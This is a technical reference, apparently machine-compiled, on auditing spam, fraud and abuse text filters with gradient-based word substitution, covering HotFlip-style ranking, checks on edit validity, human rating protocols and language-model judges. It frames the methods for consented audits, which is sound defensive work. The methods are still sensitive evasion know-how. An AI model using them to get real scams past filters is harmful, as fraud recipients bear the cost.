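# Gradient-based word substitution for auditing spam, fraud and abuse text filters

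## Text filters, gradients and adversarial audits

A text filter is a classifier that reads a message and decides whether to flag it as spam, fraud or abuse. Email providers, phone companies, banks and online marketplaces use these filters to check far more messages than their staff could read. Some senders will reword blocked messages and try again. An adversarial audit imitates this rewording with the consent of the filter's owner. The auditor edits messages that the filter classifies correctly and looks for flips, which are changes in the verdict caused by an edit.

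Word substitution replaces one word of a message with another and leaves the rest unchanged. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 40-word message has about 1.2 million possible substitutions, too many to test one by one for each of several thousand messages. An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead compute the gradient, a set of rates of change that gives a rough estimate of the effect of every substitution at once, and then test only the most promising ones.

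### From words to a verdict

A filter given the invented scam message "claim your refund today" first splits it into tokens, the units listed in its dictionary. Here every word is one token, though many models split rarer words into pieces. Each token's number in the dictionary points to an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a classifier of film reviews with a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, one shared entry for every other word, and 128 numbers per embedding, though a toy filter can use just two numbers per embedding.

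| Token | Dictionary number | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| claim | 412 | (1, 1) |
| your | 17 | (0, 0) |
| refund | 2090 | (2, 0) |
| today | 158 | (1, 1) |

The toy filter adds up the embeddings to get (4, 2), multiplies each total by a weight of 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 2, which gives a raw score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts any raw score to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.731, which the filter treats as the probability that the message is a scam. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the message. A neural filter replaces the addition with many layers of arithmetic in which a word's effect depends on the words around it, but it still goes from tokens to embeddings to a score to a verdict.

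Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold, which matters as much as the model does. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested commercial spam-checking services. One returns a score from 0 to 10, and its vendor recommends treating anything above 6 as spam. Another returns a score from 0 to 6, with a recommended cut-off of anything above 3. Changing either cut-off changes which edits flip the verdict, even if the model's weights stay the same.

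### Loss, gradient and access

Loss measures how wrong the model is about a message whose correct label is known. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the toy message, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If the filter had given the scam label a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01; at 0.10, it would be 2.30. A sender who wants the message to pass the filter therefore wants to increase the loss.

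The gradient is the set of rates at which the model's output changes as each number in its input changes slightly. If the first number in the embedding of "refund" rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the raw score goes from 1.00 to 1.05, the probability from 0.731 to 0.741, and the loss from 0.313 to 0.300. Calculus gives the rate without changing the input, and here it is −0.134 units of loss per unit of that input number. For a step of 0.1, this rate predicts a fall of 0.0134, which is close to the true fall of 0.0132 because the step is small. Replacing one word with another is a much larger step, because it changes the whole embedding. The gradient's prediction can then be far off, so the auditor has to run the edited message through the filter to be sure.

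Developers train a model by calculating how the loss responds to the weights and then adjusting them. Papernot and colleagues use the same calculus but keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. In the toy filter, the raw score responds to every word at the same rates, (0.5, 0.5), which are the weights. In a neural filter, the rates differ between positions and change when a neighbouring word changes.

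All of this requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. With black-box access, the auditor submits a message and sees only the output, which may be a score or just a verdict. A score is much more informative in practice. If an edit moves the score from 0.731 to 0.741, the auditor knows that the edit went the wrong way, but would learn almost nothing from seeing "flag" both times.

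Papers differ on what "white-box" access includes. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, include the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, includes the weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not the data. A reader therefore cannot tell from "white-box" in an audit's title exactly what the auditor had access to. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to a system's inner workings permits stronger attacks than queries alone, and that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

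### Why accuracy on ordinary messages says little

Developers usually test a filter on messages held back from the collection that supplied its training data, so the result describes senders who behave as past senders did. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained two phishing filters on a pool of public email collections. The first was a simple model that weighs words and word pairs, and the second was DistilBERT, a small neural language model. The filters reached 98.59% and 99.04% accuracy on held-back mail, but 64.00% and 63.64% on 275 emails that an earlier team had altered with automatic word- and character-editing tools.

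Most of the new errors were legitimate emails flagged as phishing (78 of 112 for the simple filter and 85 of 112 for DistilBERT). The filters still caught 87% and 91% of the altered phishing emails. They did slightly worse, 85% and 89%, on a separate set of 5,000 machine-generated phishing emails without those evasive edits. Much of the drop may therefore come from emails that look unlike the training emails, rather than from the edits. Isolating the effect of an edit requires scoring the same message before and after it.

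*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and a naive Bayes filter, which adds up separate evidence from each word. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It wrongly flagged 2 legitimate messages in every case, so a test on ordinary mail would not have revealed the problem. The experiment favored the spammer because he knew every parameter of the filter, and because WordNet's lists don't account for the surrounding sentence, so some of the 408 messages may have stopped making sense.

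### A sender who adapts

Screening for scams is formally the same task as sorting news by topic or film reviews by sentiment, but scammers have a reason to rewrite their messages to mislead the classifier. A journalist gains little when a model files a sports story under business, and so does not rewrite the story to make that happen. Dalvi and colleagues built their theory around this difference, describing classification as a game between two players. The classifier gains from each correct verdict and loses from each wrong one. The adversary can alter only malicious messages. It gains when one passes and loses something with every feature it changes, for example because a heavily rewritten spam email may no longer sell the product. Its best move is the set of edits that gets the message across the threshold with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than the gain from getting through.

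Here the filter itself causes the data to change, unlike in ordinary drift, where language and habits change slowly over time. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking drift allow the data to change, but not as a function of the classifier.

In principle, one could solve the game by finding a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues considered this generally intractable, so they had the players take turns instead. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move reduced the misses to 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms, but it had to know the spammer's costs and method. When they repeated the game with added words, the filter's performance never settled and swung between two levels. Spammers added words typical of innocent mail, which made those words common in spam. The next filter stopped treating them as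 signs of innocent mail, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were signs of innocent mail again.

The costs in this game also fix the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues gave the classifier 1 point for a correct verdict, charged it 1 for a missed spam, and charged 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email. A filter that maximises its expected points should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed

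(value of delivering good mail − value of blocking good mail) / (value of blocking spam − value of delivering spam).

With a penalty of 10, the threshold for blocking a message is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.85. It rises to about 0.98 with a penalty of 100 and about 0.998 with 1,000. The toy message, at 0.731, would reach its reader unaltered under all three. On the unaltered spam, misses rose from 94 to 124 to 165 as the penalty grew.

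A bank may give more weight to missed fraud, since a single case can empty an account, but it cannot ignore false alarms. Legitimate messages usually far outnumber bad ones. Ahmed and Pourmoafi imagine an organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, 2% of them phishing. If their simpler filter made errors there at the same rate as on ordinary mail, it would flag about 770 legitimate emails a day, while the organisation would receive 1,000 phishing emails in total. Lowering the threshold to stop a few more reworded scams would flag even more legitimate emails.

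Text is often only one of several signals a filter uses. Salman and colleagues describe text-message filtering at three layers: the phone network, which inspects routing and sending volume; the operator's gateway, which may inspect content; and the app on the phone, which may combine a text model with sender reputation, lists of reported numbers and checks on links. A bank can also use the account's history. To measure the text component alone, Salman and colleagues sent their messages from a newly registered SIM card with no history. Published laboratory classifiers detect over 99% of spam with under 1% false alarms, but the three phone apps in their test missed between 8% and 27% of unaltered spam. Those figures do not describe a complete system in which a sender's bad reputation also counts. Similarly, an auditor who changes the text model's verdict has shown a weakness in one component,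 and still has to find out whether the full system would have delivered the message.

### From linear spam filters to neural models

Most spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. They added up a weight for each word and compared the sum with a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights of such a filter doesn't need to compute a gradient, because the weights are the gradient. Dalvi and colleagues assumed the attacker had this knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called that assumption unrealistic and let their attacker only submit messages and see the verdicts. The attacker had to find a message that would pass the filter and come close to minimizing the attacker's cost function, but didn't have to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek answered the objection that such work helps spammers by arguing that learning a filter's weaknesses is the only way to fix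 them.

Attacks on text classifiers began using gradients with the arrival of neural networks. Researchers had already used gradients to fool image classifiers, where one can brighten a pixel by any small amount. Words can't be adjusted this way, because moving a word's embedding along the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no word. Papernot and colleagues instead chose a position in a review and replaced the word there with the dictionary word whose embedding lay most nearly in the gradient's direction. They repeated this at other positions until the classification changed. On average, they replaced about 9 words in a 71-word review, and all 2,000 reviews were misclassified.

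That success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the attack was tested on the model's own training reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78%. The procedure also did nothing to preserve meaning or grammar. It changed one negative review to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the model misclassified but which would confuse a reader. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, credit Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial examples for text, which is true only for neural networks, since Dalvi and colleagues were swapping synonyms in spam twelve years earlier. A year after Papernot's paper, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced *HotFlip*, which ranks all possible single substitutions from one gradient computation. Most of the gradient-based testing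 described here builds on it.

### What makes it an audit

An auditor and a fraudster can run the same code on the same filter, but the filter's owner has agreed to the audit and its limits, including which system the auditor may query, how often, and with what messages. The auditor also fixes the set of messages beforehand and counts the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate, whereas a fraudster needs only one message that works.

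Salman and colleagues' study shows how an audit can be carried out in practice, although it was research and not commissioned by a filter's owner. They randomly selected a test set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and set aside 300 of the spam messages for editing. For the app tests, they sent messages only to phones they controlled, recorded each app's version and settings, and manually logged every outcome in a spreadsheet. Another team can use such a record to repeat the test or work out why the results have changed.

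Finally, the findings go to the people who can change the filter. They need careful handling, because a list of edits that get scams past a working filter is also useful to scammers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* raises a similar worry about access, that bad actors may exploit what leaks if an auditor receives more than the job requires. The engineers who will repair the filter need the full list of flips. A public summary can give the counts, the method and the level of access, but leave out the wordings.

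## Deciding what counts as a failure

A search program will accept any edit that changes the filter's verdict, including one that turns a scam into a harmless message. A filter that lets the harmless message through has made no mistake. The auditor therefore has to write down, before the search begins, which errors matter, which messages to edit and which edits to accept. Choosing these rules afterwards would let the auditor make the failure rate almost as high or as low as they liked.

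### Which errors, on which messages

An audit of a fraud filter usually starts with scams it flags and looks for edits that get them through. The reverse test starts with legitimate messages and looks for edits that get them blocked. For example, a bank might change one word in its login-code text and find that the filter now blocks it. Nobody was trying to cause that, so rewordings the bank's staff might actually make are a fairer test than a search for the worst possible word. An audit should report the rates of missed scams and false alarms separately, because the harm each does depends on the type of traffic. Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for banking and login-code messages, where false alarms do the most harm, and for marketing-heavy traffic, where missed spam matters more.

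Some filters use more than two labels. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) distinguish attacks that aim for any wrong label from attacks that aim for a particular one in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If a filter blocks both "fraud" and "advertising", a scam edited to move from the first label to the second is still blocked, so the auditor should count only edits that change the label to "clean". The definition of each label matters too. Salman and colleagues count all unsolicited messages as spam, from advertisements to scams. A scam edited into an honest advertisement is still spam by their definition, but a filter that screens only for fraud would be right to pass it.

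The sample should contain only messages that the filter now classifies correctly, since a scam that already gets through needs no edit. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) edited only the 4,350 of 5,000 film reviews that their classifier had labelled correctly. The auditor reports existing misclassifications separately. When comparing two filters, the auditor should use messages that both classify correctly. Otherwise the weaker filter is tested on an easier set, because the hard messages it misclassified have been left out.

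Testing a filter on messages from its training data can also make it look more robust than it is. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) paired each message with each word in the vocabulary and measured the share of pairs in which the verdict stayed the same wherever the word was substituted. For a film-review classifier built on BERT, a widely used neural language model, the share was 86.4% on training reviews and 77.2% on new ones. The gap was under 2 points on their three other datasets, so the effect is not universal, but using held-out messages avoids it with little extra effort.

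Fraud types need separate quotas. If a sample has 900 parcel scams, of which 5% flip, and 100 investment scams, of which 60% flip, the overall rate is only 10.5%, and the problem with investment scams is easy to miss. Scammers send the same template thousands of times with small changes, so the auditor should keep one copy of each template to avoid counting a single weakness many times. Each language that the filter serves also needs its own quota, with raters who speak it. Most research on this subject uses short English texts, often film reviews, and its thresholds may not suit a long email in another language.

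### Checks that software can make

In an invented example, a filter flags any message that scores above 0.5. It gives this message a score of 0.81: "Your account is at high risk. Confirm your details at example.com today." Two different one-word edits bring the score below the threshold.

| | "account" → "card" | "high" → "low" |
|---|---|---|
| New score | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Same part of speech | yes | yes |
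| Reads fluently | yes | yes |
| Words changed | 1 | 1 |
| Link intact | yes | yes |
| Reader still has a reason to act | yes | no |
| Result | valid flip | invalid flip |

"Card" does not mean "account", but the message is still a scam after that edit and works in the same way. Changing "high" to "low" removes the reason to visit the site. Published search programs use automatic checks to exclude bad edits, but most of those checks would not reliably distinguish these two edits.

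Many programs require the old and new words to have similar embeddings, usually taken from a separate collection rather than from the filter. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy filter described earlier, "refund" (2, 0) and "claim" (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. But models learn embeddings from the words that appear near each word, so opposites can have similar embeddings. "High" and "low", for example, both appear with "risk", "price" and "demand". *Breaking BERT* (2025) includes a typical result, in which "cheap" has replaced "expensive".

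One remedy, called counter-fitting, adjusts the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that an attack had replaced in news stories. Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms, but on average only 0.22 of the 30 neighbours were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. About 27 had no listed relation to the original word. When BERT suggested the 30 words instead, antonyms reappeared, one for every 11 to 17 lists. Even this low rate matters, because a search tries many candidates and keeps those that change the classifier's output, which antonyms are especially likely to do.

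A synonym dictionary has a different weakness, because most common words have several senses. If it treated "account" as meaning a narrative, it would turn "Your account is at high risk" into "Your story is at high risk". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by a program that uses the WordNet database, and found that 75.4% matched the wrong sense of the word and only 20.2% the right one. These figures are approximate because software estimated the sense of each original word. The standard is also stricter than an audit needs, since "card" would fail as a synonym for "account" but still produce a working scam.

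A part-of-speech check lets a word be replaced only by another of the same part of speech, such as a noun by a noun. HotFlip uses one, as does *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a method for attacking filters that return only a verdict. The check removes many ungrammatical edits, but it can still let a word be replaced by its opposite, because opposites usually share a part of speech.

Sentence-similarity checks convert the original and edited messages into one list of numbers each and compare the lists by their cosine. In a long message, changing a single word may barely change the cosine, even if it reverses the meaning. Some programs therefore compare only the seven words on either side of the edit. The threshold also depends on the encoder, the software that produces the numbers, so it can't be interpreted unless the encoder is named. Xu and colleagues accepted a cosine above 0.8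 from one encoder, while Morris and colleagues settled on 0.98 with another.

To check fluency, programs often use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each successive word. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Real scams are often clumsy or full of abbreviations, so a fixed limit on perplexity could reject even the unedited message. Xu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the edited message's perplexity by the original's. Even so, a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning, as "Your account is at low risk" does.

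Finally, the auditor can limit the number of changed words. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a search that changed 21% of the words cut one classifier's accuracy from 77% to 6%. Two other programs changed about 13% and left accuracy at 28% and 44%. The heavier editing barely lowered the average similarity score, which was 0.83 for the first search and about 0.85 for the others. Success rates are comparable only under the same limit. This reference deals mainly with single substitutions, the tightest limit possible, but changing even one word can turn a threat into a reassurance.

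### The message must still work

None of these checks tests whether the edited message still serves the sender's purpose. A scam has to bring the victim to a website, a phone line or a bank transfer, so the auditor should lock links, phone numbers, account numbers and payment instructions before the search starts. The lock has to cover the whole item because many filters split a web address into several tokens. A search that treats each token as a word could otherwise replace part of the address and report a success for a message whose link no longer works.

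Locking details such as the phone number isn't enough, because changing "call" to "ignore" still makes the scam useless. For each type of fraud, the auditor can write down in advance what the reader must still understand: who claims to be writing, why the reader should act, and what to do. The exact amount of a fee may not matter, but the name of the bank probably does. Technical damage can also stop a message from working, so Salman and colleagues checked that their edited messages arrived intact on a phone.

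Whether the message must also look natural depends on the sender's aim. An oddly worded insult that gets past an abuse filter still hurts if its target understands it. Tonni and colleagues contrast such cases with phishing emails, which must seem plausible to people who may have learned to look for errors. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share pirated documents and don't mind signs of editing, because they want the content. An auditor should therefore treat suspicious wording as a serious defect in a fake bank notice and a minor one in a threat.

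### How people judge edited text

Morris and colleagues tested whether two well-known attack programs kept the meaning of the texts they edited. TextFooler replaces the most influential words first, while GeneticAttack repeatedly recombines edited versions of a text. For each combination of program and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful edits and collected ten ratings of each from online workers. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4.

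They then used further ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4, but the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets, including a drop from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, so most of the original success had depended on lenient rules. When the researchers removed only the word threshold, success on the film reviews rose to 52.9%. Readers therefore can't interpret a success rate without knowing the thresholds used.

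Probably more than 10.6% of those reviews had valid flips. The original film-review edits had an average rating of 3.37, so many of them could have been good, and the strict thresholds probably discarded some good edits along with the bad. In a fraud audit, such thresholds might reject the substitution of "card" for "account" and make the filter look safer than it is. It is better to search with fairly loose thresholds and have people judge the results.

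*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants, nine attack programs and more than 3,000 texts from three collections of reviews. Each participant first saw five edited and five original texts, never two versions of the same one, and labelled each as positive or negative. Participants chose the correct label for 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate that the paper emphasises. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% on texts from the best program to 55.4% on texts from each of the two worst, where guessing would give about 50%.

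The participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. They found texts with more changed words more suspicious and less clear, but labelled them correctly about as often. A limit on changed words may therefore make edits less noticeable without making them more valid.

The study's findings on grammar are less reliable. The paper reports that people noticed fewer grammar errors as more words changed, while an automatic checker found more. But the survey question was whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the reported trend for people would be backwards. A separate question avoids this ambiguity because people saw both versions and judged whether the edit had introduced errors. They answered yes for 40.6% of the edited texts, whereas the checker found errors in only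 17.7%.

Tonni and colleagues had people rate texts from 1 (surely human) to 5 (surely altered by a computer) instead of asking a yes-or-no question about suspicion. Film reviews edited by four programs averaged 2.42, against 2.05 for the originals, a much smaller difference than Dyrmishi and colleagues' percentages suggest. The choice of cut-off explains part of this. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, the suspicion rates are 27% for the edited texts and 17% for the originals. If any score above 1 counts, they are 71% and 61%. Any reported suspicion rate should therefore be accompanied by the rate for unedited messages.

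The raters often disagreed, and only 43 of the 315 texts with three ratings each received the same score from all three. The eleven automatic similarity measures that the researchers tried could not replace the raters, because none had a correlation with suspicion stronger than 0.14 in either direction. All three studies used reviews, whose readers have no money at stake, so the studies' percentages are poor predictions for fraud, though their methods are easier to apply there.

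### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and costly, so researchers increasingly ask a language model instead. Guo and colleagues, for example, use one to support their claim that their edits preserve meaning better than rival methods do. The question is whether such a judge agrees with people, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

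Suppose two raters each call 90% of flips valid and agree on 86% of them. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so most of the 86% could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a language model with two people at judging whether edited text kept its meaning, using 150 examples. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people, so by this measure the model did as well as a third person would. But judging whether two texts mean the same thing is a different task from judging whether a message would still work as a scam. Tonni and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at detecting edited text than at predicting how suspicious people would find it.

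The edits can also mislead a language model used to judge them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes attacks that change such judges' verdicts through small alterations to the text. In a fraud audit, a word that fools the filter might also fool the judge. The judge would then label the edited scam harmless, the auditor would discard the flip as invalid, and the results would omit a real weakness. The risk is greatest when the judge and the filter share a base model. A language model can sort the easy cases, but people should check a random sample of its decisions, including the flips it rejects. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators on a given task.

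### A labelling protocol

The following procedure combines the better features of these studies and adapts them to fraud.

1. **Draw the messages.** Take a random sample of the flips, not the most convincing ones. Add unedited scams and legitimate messages, and apply similar edits to some of the legitimate ones. If every message were a scam, raters could give the right label without reading, and if every edited message were a scam, odd wording would give the answer away.

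2. **Keep the raters blind.** Shuffle the messages and hide the filter's scores, the original labels and any sign of editing. No rater should see two versions of one message at this stage. Tonni and colleagues built their batches this way and put three attention checks among every 50 texts.

3. **Train the raters first.** For *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, judges had to pass a test batch before they began. A fraud audit needs fluent speakers of each language, and preferably some people who handle fraud reports.

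4. **Ask about the message alone.** Is it fraud? What does it ask the reader to do? How likely is it that a computer altered it, from 1 to 5? The second question catches scams that still look criminal but no longer lead anywhere.

5. **Then show both versions.** Ask whether the edited message still does what the original sender wanted. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

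6. **Fix the decision rule in advance.** With three raters, a flip might count as valid if at least two call the edited message fraud and at least two say that it still serves its purpose. Raters record their answers before discussing them, and the auditor keeps the original answers even if a discussion later settles the case.

The rating time is manageable. Tonni and colleagues allowed about a minute per text, so three raters would need 20 hours in total to judge 200 flips and 200 other messages one at a time, not counting the paired comparison. The audit report should give the shares of both edited and unedited scams that raters recognised as fraud, since raters miss some unedited scams too. It should also give the raw agreement and kappa for each question, broken down by language and fraud type where the samples are large enough.

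## Ranking word substitutions with a gradient

The surest way for an auditor to find substitutions is to try every word in the vocabulary at every position in a message and run each version through the filter. When Xu and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier whose vocabulary has about 30,000 words, it took an average of 720 seconds per news story and 415 seconds per film review. At the slower rate, 5,000 messages would take a graphics processor almost six weeks. Ranking the candidates with a gradient first reduces this to a few hundred tests per message.

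### The first-order estimate

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position of the message. If a new word replaces the old one at that position, the first-order estimate of the effect is

change in loss ≈ g · (embedding of new word − embedding of old word).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Each product is a rate times a distance, much as speed times time gives the length of a journey. The estimate would be exact if the rates stayed the same from the old embedding to the new one. It is called first-order because it leaves out the higher-order terms, which describe how the rates change along the way.

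The loss on a scam rises as the raw score, or logit, falls. In a filter with two labels, the loss changes at −(1 − p) times the rate of the raw score, where p is the probability the filter gives to the scam label. In the toy filter, this is −(1 − 0.731) × 0.5 = −0.134, the rate found earlier. Because (1 − p) is the same for every substitution in a message, ranking candidates by the estimated rise in loss gives the same order as ranking them by the estimated fall in the raw score.

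### One multiplication for the whole vocabulary

HotFlip uses this estimate in a different notation. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each token by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the dictionary with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. The estimated change in loss is therefore the rate for b's entry minus the rate for a's:

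∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

where J is the loss and x is the one-hot vector. To get an embedding, the model multiplies the one-hot vector by its table of embeddings, which simply picks out one row. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate for b's entry is g · (embedding of b), and the rate for a's entry is g · (embedding of a). Subtracting one from the other gives the formula above. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote their version for single characters, because their main target was a classifier that reads text letter by letter. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, write it out for words.

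The one-hot form also shows how to score every substitution at once. The auditor multiplies a table of gradients, with one row per position, by the table of embeddings. The product has one row per position and one column per vocabulary word. Subtracting the old word's value from every value in its row gives all the estimates. For a 30-word message, a 30,000-word vocabulary and embeddings of 300 numbers, this takes 270 million multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second.

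*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) uses this multiplication but leaves out the subtraction. This doesn't affect the ranking of candidates within one position, because every candidate is off by the same amount, but it can change the ranking across positions. Suppose the old word's value is 2.0 at one position and −1.0 at another, and the best candidates there have values of 3.0 and 2.5. Subtracting gives estimates of 1.0 and 3.5, so the edit at the second position should rank above the other, but without the subtraction it ranks below. The paper ranks all positions together, so an auditor who uses its formula should restore the subtraction.

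### A worked example

Consider a filter in which the two numbers of an embedding interact. With the rest of the message fixed, the raw score depends on the embedding (a, b) at one position:

z = 1 + 2a + b − 1.5ab.

The filter flags the message when z is above 0. The old word is at (1, 0), so z is 3. The rate for a is 2 − 1.5b, which is 2 here, and the rate for b is 1 − 1.5a, which is −0.5. Candidate A is at (0.2, 0.1), a move of −0.8 in a and 0.1 in b. The estimated change is 2 × (−0.8) + (−0.5) × 0.1 = −1.65, so the estimated new score is 1.35. The same calculation for two more candidates gives the following.

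| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated score | True score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.35 | 1.47 | still flagged |
| B | (−0.5, −1) | 0.50 | −1.75 | flip |
| C | (−0.9, 1.2) | −1.40 | 2.02 | still flagged |

C ranks first and is the only candidate with an estimate below zero, yet the filter still flags the message. B ranks second and does flip the filter's decision, although its estimate is above zero. An auditor who trusted the ranking would wrongly report C as a flip. An auditor who tested only candidates with estimates below zero would test only C and wrongly conclude that no candidate works. The ranking therefore gives only an order for testing, and the testing has to include candidates with estimates above zero.

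### Starting from a mask

Xu and colleagues get a better ranking by hiding the old word first. They replace it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder that the model learned to treat as a missing word, and compute the gradient at the mask. Their estimate of the logarithm of the correct label's probability, once a new word fills the gap, is

log p(masked message) + g(mask) · (embedding of new word − embedding of mask).

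The unmasked version starts from the original message:

log p(original message) + g · (embedding of new word − embedding of old word).

This logarithm is the loss with its sign reversed, so low values are promising. In the unmasked version, the first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The auditor has to include it in the masked version, where it differs between positions because hiding one word may lower the probability far more than hiding another.

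Suppose the mask in the worked example is at (0, 0), where the message scores 1 and the rates are 2 and 1. The estimated scores become 1.5 for A, −1.0 for B and 0.4 for C, so B, the real flip, now ranks first. The jumps are shorter because the mask is closer to all three candidates than the old word is, which isn't guaranteed in a real model. Still, on both datasets where Xu and colleagues compared the two versions, the masked version came closer to the brute-force result for the same computing time.

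The masked version computes one gradient per position, while the unmasked version computes one for the whole message. For 30 positions, 30,000 words and 200 checks, the computation required is as follows.

| Method | Gradient computations | Edited messages to run |
|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 0 | 900,000 |
| Unmasked estimate | 1 | 200 |
| Masked estimate | 30 | 200 |

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass, which produces the score, and one backward pass, which produces the rates. Together they take roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so the unmasked search takes about as much as 203 forward passes and the masked one about as much as 290. The masked search gives a better order, which is worth the small amount of extra computation when measuring a filter. Xu and colleagues use the unmasked version when they generate edited messages for training, where they need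 a new one for every example.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate is exact for the raw score of a linear filter, because the rates never change. In the toy filter for "claim your refund today", replacing "refund" at (2, 0) with a word at (0, 0) changes the raw score by 0.5 × (−2), or −1, as estimated. The estimate for the loss is only approximate, because the formula that converts a raw score to a loss is curved. Here the estimated rise in loss is 0.27, and the true rise is 0.38.

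In a neural filter the raw score is curved too, and the estimate's error grows quickly with the distance between the old and new words' embeddings. In the worked example, the true score minus the estimate is exactly −1.5 times the change in a times the change in b, so doubling both changes would quadruple the error. The errors are 0.12 for A, −2.25 for B and 3.42 for C, which is the farthest from the old word. Moving the embedding gradually from the old word to C would lower the score to a minimum of 1.58 about 64% of the way there, then raise it again. The estimate extends the initial fall in a straight line. An auditor can't take smaller steps, because they would rarely end at a real word.

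When a filter is very confident, the loss gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a substitution. In the worked example, the filter gives the scam label a probability of 0.953, so (1 − p) is only 0.047. For candidate B, the loss gradient predicts a rise of 0.12, but the true rise is 1.86. The estimate for the raw score was much closer, a fall of 2.5 against a true fall of 4.75. Small rates don't affect the order as long as the computer can represent them. But at a raw score of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so every rate becomes zero and the candidates can't be ranked. Li and colleagues describe a similar effect in training, where a model that is almost certain of the label has a loss near zero and produces gradients near zero. Auditors can avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the raw score. If the filter has several labels, they can use the raw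 score of the desired label minus that of the current one.

Words that the filter splits into pieces need separate treatment, because the table of estimates covers only single tokens. If a filter splits "refund" into "re" and "fund", changing one piece may produce a non-word. A three-piece replacement has no single embedding, and it lengthens the message and shifts every later token, an effect the gradient doesn't estimate. When the old and new words have the same number of pieces, the auditor can add up the estimates for the pieces. Otherwise, testing the word directly is safer.

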